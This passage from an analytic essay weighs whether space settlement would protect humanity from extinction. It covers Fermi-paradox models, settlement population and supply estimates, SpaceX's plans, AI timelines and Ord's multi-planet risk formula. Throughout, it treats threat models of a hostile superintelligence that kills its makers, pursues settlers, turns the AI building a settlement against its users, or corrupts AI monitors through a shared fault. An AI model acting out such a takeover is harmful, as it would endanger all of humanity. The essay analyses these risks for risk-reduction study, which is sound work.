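If loud civilisations expanded slowly, many young civilisations would see one filling part of their sky. A fast one arrives soon after its light does, so few young civilisations exist in the short time when they could see it coming. Because we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. The probes designed by Armstrong and Sandberg could reach that speed.

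The evidence for these expanders is thin, since it comes largely from when one species appeared. That date is much less puzzling if there were only one or two hard steps and planets of long-lived stars can't support advanced life. The model doesn't specify whether loud civilisations are machines or what they do to anyone in their path.

Berezin (2018) proposes in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* that the first life to travel between stars wipes out all its competitors to fuel its own growth, probably without noticing them, as builders flatten an anthill. On this account, we see nobody else because we are the first, and our own machines may become the destroyers. Both models describe expansion that destroys whatever is in its way, and neither gives any evidence that the destroyers would pursue survivors.

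### AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys most civilisations before they settle several planets. He thinks superintelligence could arrive on Earth within a few decades, while a self-sustaining presence on other planets may take many decades or centuries. If other civilisations develop in the same order, each would be detectable for only about 100 to 200 years.

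He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at a given time. He multiplies L by about 0.1 a year for star formation and suitable planets, then by 0.1 for the chances of life, intelligence and technology, which is an optimistic estimate. This gives 0.01 × L, or between one and two civilisations, which is too few for present searches to find.

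The silence is consistent with a low chance of life as well as with short-lived civilisations. Garrett notes that biologists often put the second factor many orders of magnitude lower. At one in a million, there would be an average of only 0.1 civilisations in the galaxy at a time, even if each lasted a million years.

Garrett imagines that AI-controlled weapons might start a nuclear war, which could destroy both a civilisation and its machines. He also imagines a superintelligence that kills its makers with an engineered virus and would survive them. He accepts that a machine civilisation would be very well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further support for a filter, but doesn't explain what would stop the machines.

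The exceptions would have to be extremely rare. Garrett's optimistic figures imply one new civilisation in the galaxy every century, or 50 million over the past 5 billion years if the rate was steady. If one in a million left behind an AI that expanded, there would have been 50 such AIs, and one would be enough to fill the galaxy. In Hanson and colleagues' model, for even one other civilisation as short-lived as Garrett's to be active in our galaxy today, the odds against a civilisation becoming loud would have to be more than 50 billion to one.

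Garrett recommends strict regulation of AI and settlement of other planets. He argues that settlers could survive a disaster elsewhere, learn from it, and test AI in isolation. On his own timetable, the settlements would come too late unless regulation slowed AI, and he calls effective regulation "very difficult, if not impossible". His advice also assumes that the AI stays where it is. If superintelligences usually stay at home or die with their makers, his advice makes sense and AI could explain the silence, but if they usually spread, settlement offers much less protection and AI cannot explain the silence.

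### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers disagree about whether a superintelligence would spread through the galaxy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the independent researcher Ivliev describes an article from the same year by Sergey Popov, who argues that rational AIs might not settle the galaxy if the main motives for doing so are prestige and romance. Ivliev answers that an AI would still want backup copies and scientific knowledge. He calculates that a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, around a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

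Ivliev expects this expansion to be quiet, with small probes and little waste heat. Since nobody has found such probes, he concludes that no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever developed self-sustaining industry in space. But nobody has searched the solar system for 10 kg objects, and if the probes are as hard to notice as he says, our failure to find one is weak evidence that none is here.

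*Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that searches might also miss civilisations because faster technological change shortens the period in which astronomers could detect them. For example, aliens who stopped using radio after a century could still be alive even though we hear nothing from them.

### What our own survival can tell us

If fast expanders had destroyed everyone in 90% of the universe, the only observers left would be in the other 10%. Nearly all of them would see an empty sky, just as they would if no expanders existed. Our survival therefore can't show that expanders are rare, because only survivors can make the observation.

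Some philosophers disagree, because they think we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist. Killers leave fewer observers, so on this view our survival is some evidence against them. Hanson and colleagues note that this reasoning also favours a universe with many quiet civilisations for each loud one.

We may also be alone. Naudé calls the odds of this almost vanishingly small, because the universe has more than 10²⁰ rocky planets and even a 1% chance of intelligent life on each would produce an enormous number of civilisations. But the 1% is a guess, and if the chance were one in 10³⁰, all those planets would probably produce none.

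Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show why this uncertainty matters. If there were a 50% chance that the galaxy has 1,000 other civilisations and a 50% chance that it has none, the average would be 500. That average makes the silence look baffling, even though there is an even chance that nobody is there. When they account for the real range of uncertainty rather than relying on an average, they find it not at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. They conclude that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about humanity's survival. By the same logic, it gives little reason for optimism about superintelligences, since there may have been none to observe.

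### How much to change the estimate

Suppose we start with a 50% chance that superintelligences usually expand between the stars. Let a be the chance that no other superintelligence has arisen near enough to matter, and let v be the chance that people in our position would see nothing even if others had arisen and expanded. If superintelligences don't expand, we are certain to see nothing. If they do, the chance of seeing nothing is a + (1 − a) × v. Bayes' rule then gives these revised chances that they expand.

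| Chance that no other arose nearby (a) | Expansion always visible (v = 0) | Visible half the time (v = 0.5) | Rarely visible (v = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 35% | 48% |
| 50% | 33% | 43% | 49% |
| 90% | 47% | 49% | 50% |

The silence makes a large difference only to someone confident both that other superintelligences have arisen and that we would see them expanding. The real possibility that we are alone is a reason to doubt the first claim, and Hanson's selection effect and Ivliev's quiet probes are reasons to doubt the second. A reduction of a few percentage points seems reasonable.

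That reduction applies to expansion between stars, so it matters mainly for refuges outside the solar system. Our telescopes could detect no trace of a superintelligence that killed everyone on its home planet, sent machines after a colony on the next one and then stopped. The silence should therefore barely change the estimated chance that a superintelligence would pursue settlers on Mars.

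## Whether a settlement could survive alone in time

A hostile superintelligence would not need to pursue settlers who would soon die for lack of spare parts. In the earlier formula, S cannot exceed E, the chance that a self-sufficient settlement exists before a superintelligence takes over Earth. E depends on how many people and industries such a settlement needs, and on whether they could be in place by then.

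### What settlers would have to make

Mars has raw materials for most basic needs, but settlers would need a lot of equipment to use them.

| Need | What Mars offers | What would be hard to make or do there |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Carbon dioxide, water ice, a little nitrogen | Pumps, seals and filters |
| Water | Ice | Drills and heated pipes |
| Food | Sunlight at less than half Earth's strength | Pressurised greenhouses, fertile soil |
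| Energy | Sunlight | Solar cells, batteries, reactor fuel |
| Medicine | Basic chemical elements | Antibiotics, vaccines, anaesthetics |
| Spare parts | Iron ore, sand for glass | Bearings, rubber, precise machine tools |
| Electronics | Silicon in sand | Computer chips |
| People | Nobody | Raising healthy children in low gravity |

The Moon has much less carbon and nitrogen. Its nights last about 14 days, so crops there might need artificial light and far more energy.

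Vehicles, computers and robots typically last about ten years. Settlers who couldn't make new ones would have roughly a decade after the last ship from Earth, and would need about ten complete sets to last a century on spares alone. Light items such as computer chips are easier to store. If each of 10,000 people used up a kilogram of chips a year, a century's supply would weigh 1,000 tonnes. Ten flights of Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, could lift that into Earth orbit, though some of the chips might fail in storage.

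Sealed habitats on Earth have had mixed results. In 1991 eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex of more than a hectare in Arizona, for two years. They grew most of their food but were often hungry. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After 16 months oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, so the managers pumped more in. In 2017 and 2018, Chinese volunteers took turns living in a smaller habitat in Beijing, Lunar Palace 1, for 370 days, and recycled about 98% of their materials. Both habitats took electricity from outside, and neither crew had to make its own machines.

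Space agencies are still far from feeding a crew on crops alone. *Mars Agriculture* (Massa, Fritsche and Wheeler, 2019) describes NASA's near-term goal as adding fresh produce to packaged food, partly to replace vitamins that may break down in storage.

Nobody has conceived or given birth to a child off Earth. Mouse embryos have developed for four days on the International Space Station, but no mammal has gone from conception to birth in space. If Mars's gravity, 38% of Earth's, is too weak for healthy pregnancies, a settlement there would die out however many people it started with, unless the settlers could have children in a rotating habitat.

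### How many settlers

A small population can be genetically healthy. With N breeding adults, it loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation. Over ten generations, ten adults would lose about 40%, but a hundred would lose only about 5%. In one simulation of a voyage lasting many generations, a starting crew of 98 was enough. Settlers could also bring frozen sperm and eggs from thousands of donors in a small container.

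A group of 98 people can carry most of humanity's common genes, but only a tiny share of its skills, and each person can do only so many jobs, so the group could not sustain an industry. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers. Settlers could use much simpler chips, but they would still need miners, chemists and toolmakers, and people to feed, heal and teach them.

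In 2020 the French researcher Jean-Marc Salotti estimated how many people would be needed to do all the work on Mars. He listed the jobs needed for survival and guessed how many hours each would take one person living alone. He then started with the 16,487 hours in a Martian year, subtracted sleep, meals, washing and rest, and treated a quarter of the people as unproductive, which left about 5,150 working hours per settler. Each productive person would work roughly 70 hours a week, including cooking, childcare and cultural events.

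People in a group can share work. If a job takes r hours for one person alone, Salotti assumes that each of n settlers spends r/nᵃ hours on it, where a is between 0 and 1. For making oxygen, a is 0.7, so each of 100 settlers spends about a twenty-fifth as long on it as one person alone would. For building habitats, a is 0.3, and each spends about a quarter as long. The minimum population is the smallest n for which all the jobs fit into the time available, which Salotti calculates to be 110.

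This number is very sensitive to his guesses. If every job had an a of 0.3, doubling the work would raise the minimum about tenfold, to 1,100, and multiplying the work by five would raise it to more than 23,000.

Salotti's settlers share one dome, grow plants in soil under sunlight, and do without computers or robots. He admits that making solar cells and spacesuits without modern tools would be difficult, and he expects the settlers to need centuries to build a modern society. If such a settlement is possible, it would have unusual advantages against a hostile superintelligence. It would have no computers to corrupt, and its people, unlike most self-sufficient settlers, could not soon build a rival.

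*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) gives an even smaller number, an initial population of 22, according to Readly (2023). The researchers simulated colonists with four personality types and counted a colony as stable if it kept at least ten people for 28 years. They say they cannot validate their results because no Mars colony exists to compare them with. The simulated colonists also had plenty of resources, so the study tests whether a small crew can keep going and doesn't show that 22 people could replace everything they need.

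Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida studied how to feed a much larger population. A million people on Mars could become self-sufficient in food within 100 years, according to their paper's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert (2019). The plan starts with about 12 people, followed by several ships carrying 100 to 200 passengers each at every launch opportunity, roughly every 26 months, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking*. A century has about 46 such opportunities, so without births, each would need between 110 and 220 ships to bring a million people in total.

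The settlers would import much of their food at first. According to the magazine Astronomy, the main limit is how fast they can build places to grow crops. Martian sunlight averages perhaps 125 watts per square metre over day and night, so if each person's crops need 10 kilowatts of light, as assumed earlier, each person needs about 80 square metres of pressurised greenhouse. A million people would need 80 square kilometres. Growing enough food would take longer partly because new people would keep arriving, so a settlement that stopped growing at 10,000 people might feed itself much sooner.

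Cannon and Britt modelled food, not medicine or machines, although Smithsonian magazine calls the million people self-sufficient. Cannon told Astronomy that the real long-term challenge is producing everything from local materials.

A million is also Musk's target. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX granted him a billion shares that he will receive only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent Mars colony has at least a million inhabitants. This condition isn't evidence that a million people are enough, or that fewer would fail. Nobody has published a tested estimate that includes advanced medicine and electronics, so the minimum could be anywhere from a few hundred people without computers to millions with them.

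### SpaceX's plans and the state of Starship

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before the company sold shares to the public, promises "species-level redundancy" by moving humanity beyond Earth. It calls a presence on the Moon a stepping stone to a civilisation on Mars. It lists passenger and cargo transport to both among its future markets, along with space tourism and asteroid mining.

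In February, Musk wrote that SpaceX could potentially build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than 10 years, while Mars would take more than 20, according to AFP's *SpaceX shifts focus from Mars to Moon, Musk says* (2026). CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* notes that it isn't clear what he means by "self-growing", and a city could grow while still depending on imports. In July, he said he expected to take up to tens of thousands of people to a base on the Moon within ten years. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reports that Musk called this a rather outrageous number, since only a dozen or so people have been there.

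His past predictions have been far too early. According to AFP, he said in 2011 that he expected astronauts to reach Mars in 10 years at best and 15 to 20 at worst, and in 2016 that passengers could leave as soon as 2024. CNN reported that in May 2025 he was still working towards landing an uncrewed Starship on Mars in late 2026. If the date for the Moon city slipped by six months every year, the city would take twenty years instead of ten.

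The company's lawyers are more careful. Martin, a business reporter for DW, notes that the filing warns about unproven technologies and lists hazards in space, including radiation, tiny meteoroids, and human injury or death.

Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026 and released its satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, but SpaceX failed to recover the booster. Wall adds in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) that SpaceX has yet to show it can fly either stage again quickly.

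The version of Starship meant to land astronauts on the Moon must be refueled in orbit, which SpaceX also has not shown it can do, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15*. NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?* gives March 2027 as SpaceX's target for an uncrewed Moon landing. The American government wants the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030, though an early outpost would hardly be self-sufficient.

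### Whether AI would arrive first

None of the main forecasts gives a date for a hostile superintelligence. They concern weaker systems, and each defines its own.

The earliest dates come from extending recent trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimate that the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, double in length every 4 to 4.5 months. In March METR tested a model that could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. At that rate, seven doublings from 16 hours would reach about 2,000 hours, a person's working year, in the second half of 2028. This is a rough extrapolation because METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. An AI that could do a year's work would also not necessarily be superintelligent.

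As of July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Their definition requires a single system that can pass a two-hour conversation test and assemble a model car, among other tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a more demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute's median expert sees an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it in 2050. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

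The table compares these dates with three dates for settlements. Musk's figures give 2036 for a city on the Moon and 2046 at the earliest for one on Mars. If the first settlers reached Mars around 2033, Cannon and Britt's century would end around 2133.

| Settlement | AI in 2028 | AI in 2032 | AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon city, 2036 | AI first by 8 years | AI first by 4 years | Settlement first by 14 years |
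| Mars city, 2046 | AI first by 18 years | AI first by 14 years | Settlement first by 4 years |
| Mars growing all its food, 2133 | AI first by 105 years | AI first by 101 years | AI first by 83 years |

The settlement comes first in only two of the nine pairs. Both combine the latest AI date with Musk's schedule, and both require his cities to be self-sufficient as soon as they exist. The settlers would have more time if superintelligence came long after these weaker systems, or if it didn't turn hostile at once. If general AI arrived in 2032, a Mars city in 2046 would be ready in time only if the takeover came at least 14 years after the AI did. An agreement to slow AI development could also give the settlers more time.

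### If AI builds the settlement

SpaceX argues in its filing that AI speeds up space exploration. NDTV reports that the Moon city will use AI from xAI, Musk's AI company, and robots that can build with little human help. If general AI arrived in 2032 and made the remaining work ten times faster, the 14 years left until a Mars city would shrink to about 17 months.

That is less time than it would take to build up a Mars settlement with today's rockets. Good launch opportunities come every 26 months and the trip takes six months, so a project that needed three rounds of deliveries would take at least 58 months from the first launch to the last arrival, no matter how well it was planned. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. AI would therefore speed up a Moon city more easily, but the Moon is closer to Earth and more exposed as a refuge.

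AI also competes with settlement for money and rockets. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI and $1.1 billion on space. SpaceX estimates in its filing that adding 100 gigawatts of computing power in orbit each year would require launching about a million tonnes annually. Wall reports that Musk is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. If each launch carried 100 tonnes, the orbital computers could take up all of that capacity.

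The more serious problem is that the AI that builds the settlement could be the one that turns hostile. It would already control the construction robots, and the settlers would depend on its designs. In the formula, AI would raise E but lower I, the factor for hostile signals and on-site AI. Suppose that without AI, E is 5% and I is 80%, so E × I is 4%. If AI raised E to 60% but lowered I to 5%, E × I would fall to 3%. If I stayed at 80%, E × I would rise to 48%. AI-assisted settlement is a good defence against other disasters, or against a different AI, provided the settlers can trust the one they use.

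### Shelters on Earth

People who want a refuge soon could build one on Earth or use places that already exist. Some remote islands have farms, doctors and power stations. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population, though the shelters are meant for short stays. Nuclear submarines make their own air and fresh water, but food limits most patrols to around three months.

| Refuge | Readiness | How long it could last alone | Exposure to a hostile superintelligence |
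|---|---|---|---|
| Large remote island | Inhabited now | Perhaps indefinitely, with simpler technology | Easy to find, and shares Earth's air and climate |
| Submarine | In service now | About three months | Hard to find until it needs food or a port |
| Sealed bunker | Possible within a few years | As long as its stores and machines last | Cannot move, and builders' records may reveal it |
| Mars settlement | No one there yet | Indefinitely, if self-sufficient | Farther away, but easy to locate |

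A space settlement would also cost far more than a refuge on Earth. Suppose 10,000 settlers each needed 100 tonnes from Earth, the figure Hein used for interstellar ships. SpaceX wants to cut the price of reaching orbit to 1% of the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. Even at that price, launching a million tonnes into Earth orbit would cost $185 billion, not counting the equipment or the flights to refuel ships bound for Mars. At $2,700 per kilogram, the price NASA gave for the first Falcon 9 rocket, the launches would cost $2.7 trillion. America's newest missile submarines cost roughly $10 billion each, and a bunker stocked for a hundred people could cost far less.

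A submarine would be harder to detect by its heat than a refuge in space, because seawater carries the heat away. But a superintelligence that controlled Earth could fill the oceans with sensors, and the crew would have to surface eventually.

How much more protection Mars offers than a bunker on Earth depends on the superintelligence's goals. If it killed everyone it could find and stopped after a year-long calculation, an undiscovered bunker with two years of food could protect its occupants about as well as a Martian city. A bunker could also protect people from an engineered disease if they sealed it in time. If the superintelligence covered Earth with industry until the oceans boiled, every shelter on Earth would fail, while a self-sufficient Martian settlement would survive at least until the superintelligence sent machines after it. Mars therefore offers the most extra protection against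 an agent that destroys Earth but is slow to leave it, and only if the settlement is finished before that agent exists.

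## How spreading out changes the total risk of extinction

How much a settlement lowers the total risk of extinction depends on which disasters would strike it as well as Earth, and on what new ones the settlers might cause.

Suppose that in a given century there is a 1% chance that everyone on Earth dies and a 20% chance that everyone on Mars dies. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.2%. If every disaster that killed everyone on Earth also killed everyone on Mars, the chance would be 1%, the same as if no one had settled Mars.

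### Which disasters would strike every settlement

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated how likely various risks are to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The table adds a rough judgement of whether the same event would destroy a self-sufficient settlement on Mars.

| Risk | Ord's estimate | Would the same event destroy a Martian settlement? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost certainly not |
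| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | No, because the ash stays in Earth's air |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Only if someone also fired missiles at Mars |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Possibly, through infected travellers or a second release |
| Hostile AI | 1 in 10 | Very likely, in Ord's view |
| Vacuum decay | No separate figure | Yes, if it is possible at all |

Ord put the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6, of which asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war together make up about 0.11 percentage points. A settlement that gave complete protection against these three would therefore remove less than a hundredth of the total. It could do much more against engineered pandemics, because the six-month trip to Mars serves as a quarantine. Halving the pandemic risk would lower the total by about 1.7 percentage points, roughly fifteen times as much as eliminating the other three risks.

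These figures are one philosopher's judgements, and they include catastrophes that some people survive. Still, if they are roughly right, the risk of an asteroid impact, which advocates often mention, is a weak reason to settle space this century.

The correlation between settlements' risks also depends on where the settlements are. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists solar superflares and nearby supernovae among the dangers that could destroy a civilisation around one star but not one that had spread across the galaxy. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light and eventually reach every settlement.

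### What the claim about AI assumes

Ord claims in the same book that AI risk is almost completely correlated between planets, which depends partly on whether a hostile superintelligence would pursue settlers. He assumes that S in the earlier formula, the chance that a settlement survives after such an agent has defeated Earth, is close to zero. That would be right if nearly every such agent hunted the settlers, took their resources or attacked them by signal, but not if many had limited goals and stopped before they reached Mars. Even without pursuit, both planets could fail together if the settlers relied on the same AI as people on Earth and it had a hidden fault.

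AI is the largest risk in the table, so even a small S would matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone on Earth. If S were 5%, a settlement would lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, more than four times the reduction from complete protection against asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war. But this benefit would disappear if the settlement also raised that 10% chance to a little over 10.5%.

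Humanity could also survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. If a few thousand people lived on in tunnels while a superintelligence kept the rest of the universe for itself, humanity would have escaped extinction but lost nearly all of its potential.

### Ord's model of many planets

In a 2025 comment on Stone's essay, Ord offered a simple model of how the number of planets affects the risk. In each century, every planet has an independent chance p of destroying civilisation on that planet alone, and an independent chance g of destroying it everywhere. If at least one planet survives the century, its people resettle the others. With n planets, the total risk per century is

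1 − (1 − g)ⁿ × (1 − pⁿ)

When the risks are small, this is close to pⁿ + n × g. An extra planet makes it less likely that local disasters strike every planet in the same century, but also adds one more place where a general disaster could start.

Ord set p at 10% and g at one in a million. The last column of the table below illustrates the effect of raising g to 1%, where each planet would have a 1% chance per century of building a hostile superintelligence that reached and destroyed all the others.

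| Number of planets | Total risk per century, g = one in a million | Total risk per century, g = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 5.9% |
| 12 | 0.0012% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | Almost 100% |

With Ord's numbers, the risk is lowest at about six planets. A seventh would lower the risk from local disasters by 0.9 in a million but raise the risk from general ones by one in a million. If each planet instead added a general risk (g) of 1%, the total risk would be lowest with two planets, and higher with twelve than with one.

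g depends partly on how likely a hostile superintelligence is to pursue people on other planets. If each planet has a chance b of building one, and it has a chance k of destroying all the other planets, then g is b × k. With b at 1% and k at 10%, the best number of planets rises to three and the lowest total risk falls to about 0.4%. If no hostile superintelligence ever harmed anyone beyond its own planet, this danger would not limit the number of planets.

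### How far to trust the model

Ord calls his model overly simple and his numbers arbitrary, but the formula still gives a useful test. Settling a second planet lowers the total risk only if p is greater than g / (1 − g), which roughly means that local disasters must be more likely than disasters that destroy everyone.

Ord's own estimates for the coming century do not meet this condition. If p is 3%, mostly from pandemics, and g is 10%, from AI, then adding a second planet exactly like Earth would raise the total risk from 12.7% to 19.1%.

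But a real settlement would have far fewer AI researchers than Earth, so it would be less likely to build a hostile superintelligence. On the same figures, it would lower the total risk if its chance of building one was less than about 29% of Earth's. If the settlement also had a 50% chance of dying out from local causes during the century, the limit would fall to about 15%. A struggling colony of 10,000 people would probably be well below either limit, but a large Martian city that attracted AI companies might not be.

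Ord doubts that adding people affects the risk in the same way as adding planets. He thinks good government can protect a star system from its most irresponsible citizen, whereas one irresponsible star system may be enough to endanger a whole galaxy. If so, a colony that followed Earth's laws would add less danger than an independent one of the same size.

The model also assumes that survivors can resettle every lost planet within a century. Without resettlement, local disasters would have about an 8% chance of emptying all six planets within a thousand years. With it, the total risk over that period would be less than 0.01%. Resettling Earth might be possible after an asteroid impact, but not while a hostile superintelligence occupied it.

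Finally, the model assumes that both chances stay constant, but the danger from AI might not. Sharmake, another commenter on the essay, expects superintelligence to arrive before much settlement of space, and then to advance so fast that rogue settlers have little time to escape. In that case, the first superintelligence might destroy all the planets or prevent anyone else from building a hostile one, so each planet would not face a new 1% risk every century.

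### Whether settlers would create new dangers

Deudney argued in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that expanding into the solar system would create catastrophic risks. Gottlieb (2023) groups these into six dangers in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* Settlers could fight more violent wars, use asteroids as weapons, abandon restraints on dangerous technology, or live under totalitarian rule. They could also diverge into hostile cultures and species, or invent threats nobody has yet imagined.

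Gottlieb answers that many of these dangers would exist on Earth anyway, and that settling space could reduce some of them. For example, people stationed around the solar system could reach more of the threatening asteroids, and sooner, than people launching only from Earth. He therefore doubts that the total asteroid risk would rise, even if settlers could use asteroids as weapons.

Natural asteroids pose very little extinction risk to begin with. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, gives the traditional estimate of the chance of an impact that kills everyone as about 10⁻⁸ a year, or one in a million per century. If settling space created more than a one-in-a-million chance per century that somebody would steer a large asteroid into Earth, the total risk would rise even if people deflected every natural one. It's hard to be confident that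 the chance would stay below that level.

Gottlieb also disagrees with Deudney about AI. Deudney fears that settlers would drop legal limits on building superintelligence. Gottlieb replies that settlers would know distance from Earth didn't protect them from it, so they would have no reason to relax. But he assumes that settlers accept Ord's view of the risk. People who had moved to Mars because they thought distance would protect them might take more chances there. They might also decide that they needed their own superintelligence for defense.

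### Torres and Ćirković on war between worlds

The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, made a related argument in a 2018 paper inspired by Deudney's book, and summarised it in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Torres argued that people on different worlds would evolve, modify their bodies and brains, and develop their own languages and religions, until they could hardly understand one another. Each world would then build weapons in case the others attacked, and the others would see those weapons as preparations for attack.

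On Earth, a state can stop such a spiral between its citizens because it has a monopoly on force. Torres argues that a cosmic government would respond too slowly to do the same. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to get back. Threats of retaliation would not keep the peace either, because a civilisation with a huge number of neighbours might be unable to tell which one attacked it.

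The argument about slow government applies to other stars but hardly to Mars. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can function if messages take up to about three months to arrive and an army up to about six. Mars is within the limit for messages and roughly at the limit for an army, while Proxima Centauri is far beyond both.

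Ćirković replies that people will probably become just as diverse if they stay on Earth, where their enemies would be much closer. To prevent that diversity, a government would have to suppress people's freedom to change, which he finds repugnant. He also argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, so beings no longer shaped by biological evolution might be more peaceful. He thinks they would have little reason to fight over resources in a galaxy with billions of undefended stars.

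Ćirković is especially dismissive of Torres's suggestion that future civilisations might have weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, more than would be released by converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. In *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković (2022) adds that humans already have weapons capable of destroying their habitat, and that this threat will remain as long as they live on only one planet.

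These replies work well against the fear of constant war between distant human civilisations, but much less well against the fear of a hostile superintelligence, which could attack for instrumental reasons without having inherited any aggression. Ćirković also exempts cases of "huge technological imbalance" from his claim that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage, and human settlers facing a superintelligence would be such a case.

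### When one civilisation in a galaxy is enough

Stone's argument doesn't depend on wars being common, because a single civilisation could cause a disaster that destroyed all the others. If N civilisations each have a chance q per century of causing such a disaster, the chance that none does so for t centuries is (1 − q) to the power N × t. With 100 million civilisations and a q of one in ten billion, the total risk is about 1% per century and 63% over ten thousand years.

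Stone is certain that superintelligence is possible and puts the chance that a hostile one would end a galactic civilisation at 80%. He would ban interstellar travel until people had a government that knew every way to cause such a disaster, could see anyone trying and had the power to stop them. He admits that he is basically describing God. He doesn't favour rushing to Mars either, since almost all the disasters that settlers might escape would leave Earth at least as habitable as Mars.

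Ord agrees that the number of civilisations creates a serious problem. He thinks humanity might be able to reduce the risk to 1% per century within a few centuries. But to keep the total at 1% with 100 billion settled star systems, each would need a risk of about one in ten trillion. Most settlements wouldn't have to meet this requirement if they couldn't cause a general disaster, for example because they contained only machines, or people living with simple technology or in virtual worlds.

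Some commenters thought people would solve the problem before spreading out. One, Buck, suggested sending AI monitors with settlers to enforce laws. Finnveden thought interstellar travel would be so slow and difficult that very capable AIs would have time to find good solutions first, provided humanity had managed to make those AIs share its goals.

Monitors would add a risk of their own, because the same fault could turn all of them hostile. Suppose each planet has a 0.01% chance per century of starting a general disaster without monitors, and that monitors would prevent all such disasters but have a 1% chance of turning hostile everywhere. Monitors would then cut the total risk from about 10% to 1% if there were 1,000 planets, but raise it from 0.1% to 1% if there were ten.

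Finnveden also questioned Stone's estimate of a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. The survey behind that estimate found a much lower chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could cause anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden countered with the example of a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kg. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg.

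Dan Keys, another commenter, said the essay's title could mean two things. He was inclined to agree that more than half of very large, advanced civilisations would destroy themselves in this way, but he rejected the claim that almost all would. Stone said that by "probably" he meant just over 50%.

### How Gottlieb weighs the two sides

Gottlieb suggests comparing each danger with what it would be if humanity stayed on Earth, separately for settlements on Mars, elsewhere in the solar system and around other stars. Greater distance makes disasters in different settlements less correlated, but it also makes cooperation harder and lets people's values drift apart. He considers it plausible that distance would not protect people from AI, as it does from other dangers. Following Ord, he sees settling space as a way to remove the part of the total risk that is uncorrelated between settlements.

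The money spent on settling space might reduce risk more if people spent it on something else. But as Gottlieb and Ord point out, space inspires people, so some of that money would never have gone to other ways of reducing risk. Gottlieb also notes that his argument doesn't require settlement to begin now. Waiting could make settlement cheaper and safer, though it would leave humanity on one planet for longer.

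His framework also covers whether the future would be worth having. He asks how many people would have to live in a utopia to make a world worth creating if the other 100 people in it suffered extremely. Someone who answers 10,000 thinks 100 happy lives outweigh one of extreme suffering. If they expect the future to contain 1,000 happy lives for every miserable one, they have reason to concentrate on preventing extinction. If they expect only ten, they should care more about making the future better than about ensuring it happens.

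Gottlieb's own answer, if pressed, is that humanity should settle space, but he isn't especially confident.

### Whether settlement could make humanity safe for good

As with the yearly chance of pursuit, a constant risk is eventually fatal, so Ord says that lasting survival requires the total risk to fall by a constant fraction each century. If the risk started at 10% per century and halved every century, humanity would have about an 81% chance of surviving forever.

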